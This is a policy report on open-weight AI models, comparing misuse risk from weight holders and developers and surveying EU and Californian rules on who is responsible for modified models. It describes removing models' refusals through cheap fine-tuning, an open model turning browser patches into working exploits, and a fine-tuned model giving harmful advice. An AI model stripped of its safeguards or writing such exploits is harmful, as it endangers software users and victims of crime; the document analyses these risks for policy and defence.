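People might pool their computers instead. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, discuss an experiment in which training over a network 100 times slower than a data centre's took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. They suggest that if this kind of training improved greatly, it could combine more computing power than the largest laboratories own. But pooling on that scale would take a lot of cooperation, and a secret criminal group would have trouble recruiting thousands of strangers.

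Developers can also run many more copies of a model at once, though even a small budget buys a lot of attempts. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At $46 each, $10,000 would pay for 217 runs. If each run had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 89%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a failed attack can alert the target, but this may matter less to an attacker who can choose among thousands of targets.

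Expert staff are harder to replace. A developer has hundreds of people who know what to ask a model for and can recognise a working attack, while a typical weight holder has none. This lack of expertise protects the public less as each generation of models gets better at working alone.

### Oversight

A developer faces pressures that an anonymous holder of model weights can often avoid. Regulators know where to find it, and in June a government order led Anthropic to shut down two models within hours. Its customers can leave, and its investors have money at stake. Companies also publish rules for themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that the number of companies publishing safety frameworks for their most advanced models more than doubled during 2025.

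Employees can also report a company's plan to misuse its own model. Suppose the plan requires the help of 50 people, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 64%. Someone working alone faces no such risk. This protection would shrink if AI agents did most of the work, because the plan would need fewer people.

Developers also escape some controls that apply to everyone else. A company can run its own model without the filters it imposes on customers, and because it keeps the logs, outsiders may learn what it did only if an employee talks or an investigator gets access. The developer therefore has few technical limits on what it does internally. Someone who holds the weights has similar freedom over one copy, but is much harder to identify than a visible organisation like the developer.

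The second *International AI Safety Report* treats open weights as a greater concern partly because they are hard to monitor and withdraw. This is a good reason to think weight holders face less oversight than users of hosted models, but it is less useful for comparing them with the developers themselves.

Chan and colleagues add a problem that arises when many people share the work, for example by merging models they have modified separately. Somebody should then test the result for dangerous abilities, but thorough tests need experts and can take a lot of time and money. It is hard to make a loose group of contributors pay for this, especially if they are anonymous, whereas a single company can be identified and has a budget.

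### Numbers and intentions

The strongest argument that the misuse risk matches the developer's own is the number of people who have the model. Only a few organisations can train a model like GLM-5.3, but far more people have downloaded it. Nearly all of them are harmless, but no selection process keeps out the rest. Criminals who would never get a job at a leading laboratory can download the model's published weights.

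Chan and colleagues explain how cheaper fine-tuning could increase the number of attackers even if nobody's intentions changed. They imagine a range of small groups that already want to carry out an attack. Each weighs what it hopes to gain against the downsides, including the risk of being caught. Fine-tuning doesn't change the gain, but a model that can coach a group through difficult steps makes the attack easier, so more of the groups find it worthwhile.

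Cheaper fine-tuning helps defenders as well as attackers, for example by making it easier to monitor threats or find software flaws before criminals do. Chan and colleagues argue that it still makes attacks cheaper on balance, but they acknowledge substantial uncertainty about the balance between attack and defence. They also wrote in 2023 that the models of the time didn't seem helpful for their main example, a chemical attack, and that their argument applied more to later generations.

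Recorded misuse supports the argument about numbers most clearly for sexual images. Thousands of people have made or requested abusive images of real people, often with modified models. A legitimate developer has no reason to produce such images and would be ruined if it did so deliberately, so weight holders as a group almost certainly pose a greater risk of this harm than deliberate misuse by the developer. The number of weight holders matters much less for harms that depend on reach or on the very best models, such as covertly manipulating a large share of the public.

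### What open weights add to the risk of hacking

The usual measure of whether a published model makes the world more dangerous is marginal risk, the risk the model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Comparing weight holders with developers doesn't measure this. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst describes the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open-weight models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, judges how easily defenders could deal with the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies and found too little research to measure marginal risk properly.

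One test case is a criminal who attacks a browser through a flaw its makers have already fixed. The makers of Firefox publish changes to its code before users receive the updated browser. Someone who studies a change during that delay can work out the flaw and attack people who still have it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each.

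Skilled attackers could exploit previously unknown software flaws before AI, and many criminals don't need to. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic attackers do well enough with flaws that are years old, because so many computers are never updated. Writing in September, Sanabria had seen no rise in the use of previously unknown flaws. Criminals can also misuse hosted models, as the attackers in Mexico did with Claude and ChatGPT. The risk is therefore already considerable without open weights.

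Existing defences include automatic updates, network monitoring and keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready, but secrecy can fail. In October 2026, several groups found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. They planned to distribute the fix before announcing the flaw, but the news came out more than six hours early, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

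The PHP flaw was one of many that month, which some people began to call "Black October". The groups that found the PHP flaw used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. The episode shows that AI can find serious flaws in widely used software, but not that open-weight models added to the number.

So most of the evidence of added risk comes from tests like Lee's. Before GLM-5.3, someone who wanted an AI model to write these exploits might have had to get past a company's safeguards and risk a ban. Now that person can pay about $1,000 and keep the work private. This does add to the risk, though it helps a moderately skilled criminal more than a state agency with its own experts.

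Defenders can reduce the misuse risk. Browser makers could shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, and companies can use the same models to check their own code. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. Four months of preparation may be enough for a well-funded software company, but a hospital with old equipment could need years.

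It remains unclear, among other things, how many criminals have the skill to turn an exploit into a successful crime and how many attacks with private models go unnoticed. The baseline also matters, because if each new open-weight model is compared only with the previous one, every release can look harmless while the total risk grows. Ten releases that each added 10% to the risk would multiply it by about 2.6. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models has this weakness, but its comparison with o3 does not.

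### Why there has been no disaster yet

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks warnings about them have gone too far. In *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, published in October 2026, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that caused so much alarm in Mythos Preview, yet more than a month after its release there was "little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert concluded that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more security incidents but no sudden change in the kind of risk.

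This objection is serious because it rests on checking the warnings against what has happened. No publicly known attack has been clearly tied to a modified GLM-5.3. But a month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and an attack run from a private copy may leave no trace of the model.

Lambert (2026) revisited the argument after the October disclosures in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Lambert largely stands by it but admits to being "nervous about it", and doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive period in which companies have to change how they handle software. Lambert also points out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. In one of Epoch AI's tests, for example, the criminal would still have had to get victims to visit a malicious website.

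Even if Lambert's argument is right, it doesn't settle whether people who hold the weights are as dangerous as the developer. If a model with Mythos's abilities does less damage than people feared, its developer could do less damage with it too. The argument lowers the estimated risk from both more than it changes the ratio between them.

Another objection is that these abilities have already spread too far for one more release to matter. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that they no longer think AI hacking can be limited to well-meaning people. That may be correct in the long run, but defenders can fix a lot of software in a few months, so delaying the spread can be worthwhile even if it is inevitable.

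### The weakness that closed models share

Gomes objects to treating open models as dangerous and closed ones as safe. Qi and colleagues removed refusals both through OpenAI's fine-tuning API and from downloaded weights, so a ban on publishing weights would not by itself stop people from removing them. Gomes also argues that restrictions can push people towards services and supply chains that are harder to supervise. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the US Department of Justice. On this view, a government that limits open weights may see less of what people do with AI without reducing the danger by much.

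Gomes's point about fine-tuning holds for trained refusals, but closed models keep some other safeguards. Gomes also writes that the weakness affects any model whose developer offers fine-tuning, "which includes most commercial offerings". That claim was more persuasive before OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service.

The argument about displacement is harder to answer. The smuggling figure shows that people evade limits on chips, which doesn't prove that they would evade limits on weights. Some probably would, because leading open-weight models now come from several companies in at least two countries. If only one government restricted publication, its citizens could download models from elsewhere.

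### Openness as a limit on developers' power

Some people defend open weights because they distrust developers more than they distrust the public. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies and draw attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. Chan and colleagues worry about accessible fine-tuning, but they also warn that wealthy companies and states could use AI to shape what the public believes. They suggest that wider access could let civil society build its own models to check facts or represent people's interests.

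In the example with 100,000 weight holders, the group looked far more dangerous than the developer partly because the developer had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting serious misuse. Someone who thinks a company with unmatched AI would be strongly tempted to abuse its position should use a higher number and also count harms other than crime, such as secretly influencing an election.

Published weights are a partial remedy at best. They give people an alternative to a slanted chatbot, and researchers can examine them for hidden behaviour. But they don't reduce the power of a developer that keeps its strongest model private, and many people can't run the largest models. Gomes cites research from 2024 that found only 39 countries with public cloud data centres, 30 of which offered GPUs. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, so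 much of the power to use open models at scale would stay in the countries that already have it.

Open-weight models limit a developer's power more when they catch up quickly with its best models. If they trail by three months, the developer can't exploit its lead for long, but software companies also have only three months to prepare before criminals get the same abilities. A longer lag would give defenders more time but also prolong the developer's advantage.

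## Who is legally responsible for a modified model

Under European product law, a workshop that fits stronger motors to lawnmowers and resells them can become the maker of a new product. It must then complete the same safety checks and paperwork that the original maker had to. Lawmakers have applied this idea to AI, so they have had to decide how much someone must change a model before taking on a developer's duties.

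These rules matter most for people who supply modified models to others. Someone who uses a model to commit fraud is guilty of fraud regardless of who trained it, although the police must still identify and find that person.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, distinguishes a model from an AI system, the finished product built around a model. Systems used for purposes such as hiring or border control count as high-risk. The "provider" of such a system, usually the company that developed it and sells it under its own name, must manage its risks, document it and show that it meets the Act's requirements.

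Article 25 makes another business the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, an unofficial copy of the law, defines a substantial modification as a change that the original provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. The amount of training doesn't matter, so a firm that spends $6 fine-tuning a downloaded model to rank job applicants and then sells the result is the provider of a high-risk system.

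The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept these three situations and specified what the original provider must give the new one: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in its terms of use can leave the modifier to do the compliance work without its help.

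The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The firm that ranks job applicants doesn't have these duties yet. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, was still writing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

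### A third of the original training compute

Since August 2025, the Act has had separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the original training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

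The Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes the provider of such a model, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. A modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, measured in number of operations. The Omnibus didn't change this test because it amends the Act, not the guidelines.

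The table applies the test to the imaginary 70-billion-weight model, with the same chip speed and prices as before.

| | Operations | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Original pre-training | 6.3 × 10^24 | $8.75 million |
| One-third threshold | 2.1 × 10^24 | $2.9 million |
| Fallback threshold, if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute | 3.3 × 10^22 | $46,000 |
| Threshold in the Commission's 2025 draft | 3 × 10^21 | $4,200 |
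| Small fine-tuning run | 4.2 × 10^18 | $6 |

The small run could be enough to remove a model's refusals, but the threshold is 500,000 times its compute. Anthropic used more compute to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, about 2,200 GPU-hours. At the same speed, that is roughly 3.2 × 10^21 operations, a tenth of the fallback threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback threshold is a hundred times higher.

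The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changed. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. A company could cross the compute threshold by teaching a model Finnish, without making it any more dangerous.

The Commission accepts that compute is an "imperfect proxy" but prefers it because most developers can estimate it fairly easily. It also argues that a modifier who uses this much compute has probably used a lot of new data, which makes a copyright policy and a data summary worthwhile. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would treat modifiers of large models more strictly. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, but expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute.

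These are good reasons to spare a hotel from writing a copyright policy for its checkout assistant, but weaker reasons to use the same threshold to decide who must assess systemic risk. The draft's fixed threshold, described in Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, would have covered many more modifiers, but it was still about 700 times the compute used in the small run.

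A regulator could treat a modification that used little compute as significant, because the one-third test is only an indicator and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. But modifiers will probably rely on the one-third threshold, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* says they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", namely when they use more than a third of the original compute.

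The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to the guidelines, the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the safety duties for the new version.

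Customers of a fine-tuning API are even less likely to become providers, because the developer keeps the weights and the Commission regards control of them as an important factor in deciding who modified a model. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, adds that further training by or for the original provider never creates a new model.

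### What the developer has to foresee

The Commission defends the threshold partly by arguing that a developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. On that reading, the original developer's risk assessment should cover the $6 removal of refusals, even though someone else removes them.

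A developer's duty to foresee modifications is separate from a modifier's liability for making them. A developer could breach its duty by never testing its model with refusals removed, even if nobody misuses the model. A company that sells a dangerous modified version could be liable even if the developer met its legal duties.

The Omnibus applies this division to sexual images. It bans supplying an AI system whose purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans supplying a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". How the provider released the system, including whether it was open-source, can affect what counts as a reasonable correction after misuse. This is close to what the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch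 had asked for in April, when its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that open-source providers who take suitable precautions shouldn't be liable when other people misuse their systems.

The small add-on files that people use to make fake nudes will test this wording. Applying one takes seconds, but somebody had to train it first. If a court sees the add-on as a significant modification, the developer of the original image model probably isn't responsible. If it doesn't, the developer has to guard against add-ons, which existing methods can't do reliably. The maker of the add-on might argue that a file that can't run by itself isn't an AI system.

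The Omnibus also bans using a system for these purposes, but the AI Act doesn't apply to people who use AI privately and non-professionally. National criminal law therefore has to deal with most of the people who request or make such images on anonymous forums.

### The new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of personal data can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless, though they still have to show that a defect caused the damage.

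Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, counts as its manufacturer. Product safety law determines what is "substantial". Where that law has no definition, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. Neither test depends on compute, and the Commission states that its guidelines on general-purpose models don't apply to liability law. A company could therefore spend $6 on fine-tuning and become the manufacturer of a defective product without becoming the provider of a general-purpose model.

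Someone who modifies a product has a defence if the defect is in a part that the modification did not affect. This is simple to apply to a lawnmower with a new motor and old blades, but hard to apply to a model. Fine-tuning can change every weight, and training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others. For example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank after it was trained on bad car advice. A court might need to compare the model's behaviour before and after the modification to decide who caused the defect.

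The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption would probably cover a hobbyist who uploads a modified model for free, but it might not cover a company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid service. A manufacturer that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

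The directive will be of limited use against deliberate misuse. A hospital couldn't use it to recover its own losses from a ransomware attack, because only individuals can claim. A patient harmed in the attack could claim, but would have to persuade a court that a model is defective because a criminal can make it follow their instructions. The patient would also need an identifiable defendant who could pay damages, which rules out many anonymous uploaders.

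### California and Congress

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for modified copies of their models, but the bill did not become law. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives", including copies fine-tuned by other people, enabled catastrophic harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. Someone who modified a model would have taken over as its developer only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

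Under California's SB 1047, the original developer of a covered model would have been responsible for taking precautions against someone removing its refusals for a few thousand dollars. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it regulated models by size and cost when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

California's SB 53, adopted in 2025 and in effect since January 1, 2026, mainly requires transparency from developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. They must publish a report before releasing a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, including deaths or injuries resulting from someone stealing or modifying weights without authorisation. The largest developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A person who downloads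 a model and fine-tunes it with little compute has none of these duties, and the law doesn't make the developer liable to victims of the modified version.

| Rule | Who becomes responsible for a modification | A $6 fine-tune that removes refusals |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on high-risk systems | Whoever substantially modifies one or creates a high-risk use | Covered only if the system is high-risk |
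| EU rules on general-purpose models | As a guide, whoever uses over a third of the original compute | The modifier is not the provider |
| EU product liability | Whoever substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially | The modifier may be liable |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that have used over 10^26 operations | The modifier is not covered |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Whoever uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | The original developer would have kept its duties |

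Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer, but none had become law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced one. An approval requirement would matter most for open weights, because nobody can recall them after release. Another of the proposals, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That wording doesn't clearly cover a modified model that does exactly what a criminal intends.

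No general federal ban on publishing weights appears to have passed, and in October Zhou reported that Washington was not banning Chinese open-weight models either.

### What licences and hubs can do

A licence works best against a business that has a reputation and assets to protect. If the business breaks the terms, the developer can withdraw permission, sue for damages or ask a court to stop the use. But the developer has to find out about the breach first, and a licence can't disable a copy of the model. Its terms also can't take away an injured person's rights under the Product Liability Directive.

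It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because a computer produces them automatically. If it doesn't, a developer may have to rely on a contract, which generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who gets the model from a third party may never have seen the terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses the Chinese military researchers' work with Llama to argue that technical access to weights is a more pressing concern than legal restrictions.

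Restrictive licence terms can also leave the developer with more documentation to produce. The EU exempts providers of open-source models from some of its documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption applies only if anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute the model, so a provider whose licence bans commercial use would not qualify.

A model repository has fewer legal duties than the people who use it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the model's provider is the developer that uploads a general-purpose model, not the repository that hosts it. EU law on online services generally protects a host from liability for illegal material until it learns of the material and fails to act. This protection is less likely to cover a company that runs a modified model and sells access to it under its own brand, because that company is supplying a product.

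*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, after a release, hubs and other companies that distribute or run the model take over identity checks and monitoring from the developer. The paper also notes that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Hubs could require uploaders to keep the original terms, but few laws give them a reason to check.

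### Deciding before release

Tse and colleagues wrote the framework for Concordia AI and Z.ai, which published it in November. The framework divides models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model if the risk is acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. The developer should release a yellow-zone model in stages or restrict access to it, and should not publish a red-zone model until a new assessment clears it.

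The developer places a model in a zone by considering what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will use it and how well society could cope. The framework recommends a lower danger threshold for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the developer can't rely on filters and account bans to reduce the risk. It also says that a model that is acceptable in a resilient society could be unacceptable in a more vulnerable one. Since published weights are available almost everywhere, a developer would have to plan for the more vulnerable societies.

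The most useful requirement is to test likely modifications before release. Testers with full access to the weights would fine-tune, edit and merge the model to find the most harm it could do, then compare that with what people can already get elsewhere. The developer would repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the training, tools or release method. Models that surpass the best closed ones would need the most testing and an outside audit, while much weaker models would need only simple checks.

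A developer that limits a model to approved users can still cut them off if they use it through an API. If they receive the weights, any of them can leak a copy, as happened with LLaMA. Özcan and colleagues also favour several tiers of access, with developers opening a model further only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks.

The framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release because security partners tested it before Z.ai published the weights. Z.ai is not an independent judge of its own release, and the framework doesn't put GLM-5.3 in a zone. Placing it in the green zone looks hard to justify, because the model is good at hacking and its refusals are easy to remove. The framework is voluntary and sets no numerical limits, so another developer could follow the same steps and reach a different decision.

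### Cost, borders and small developers

Testing a modified model can be expensive even when modifying it is not. Finding out whether the model could help someone make a weapon takes specialists and secure facilities, which a university group may not have. Lighter checks for weaker models reduce this burden, but a small team may need outside help to show that its model is weak enough to qualify.

Strict liability for every modified copy would be even harder on developers of open-weight models, who can't monitor the copies or reliably prevent modification. Many would probably stop publishing weights. If developers had no responsibility for modified copies, they would have little reason to filter their training data or test how their models behave once refusals are removed. A duty of reasonable care falls between the two, but while tamper resistance remains weak, it may require little more than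 filtering, testing and sometimes deciding not to publish.

National rules also differ, and weights cross borders easily. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that supply models in the EU, but it would be hard to enforce against an anonymous uploader abroad.

A foreign developer can also avoid being the provider by clearly barring people from distributing or using its model in the EU. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines. A small firm could then have to document the training of a model it downloaded for free and whose developer won't answer its questions.
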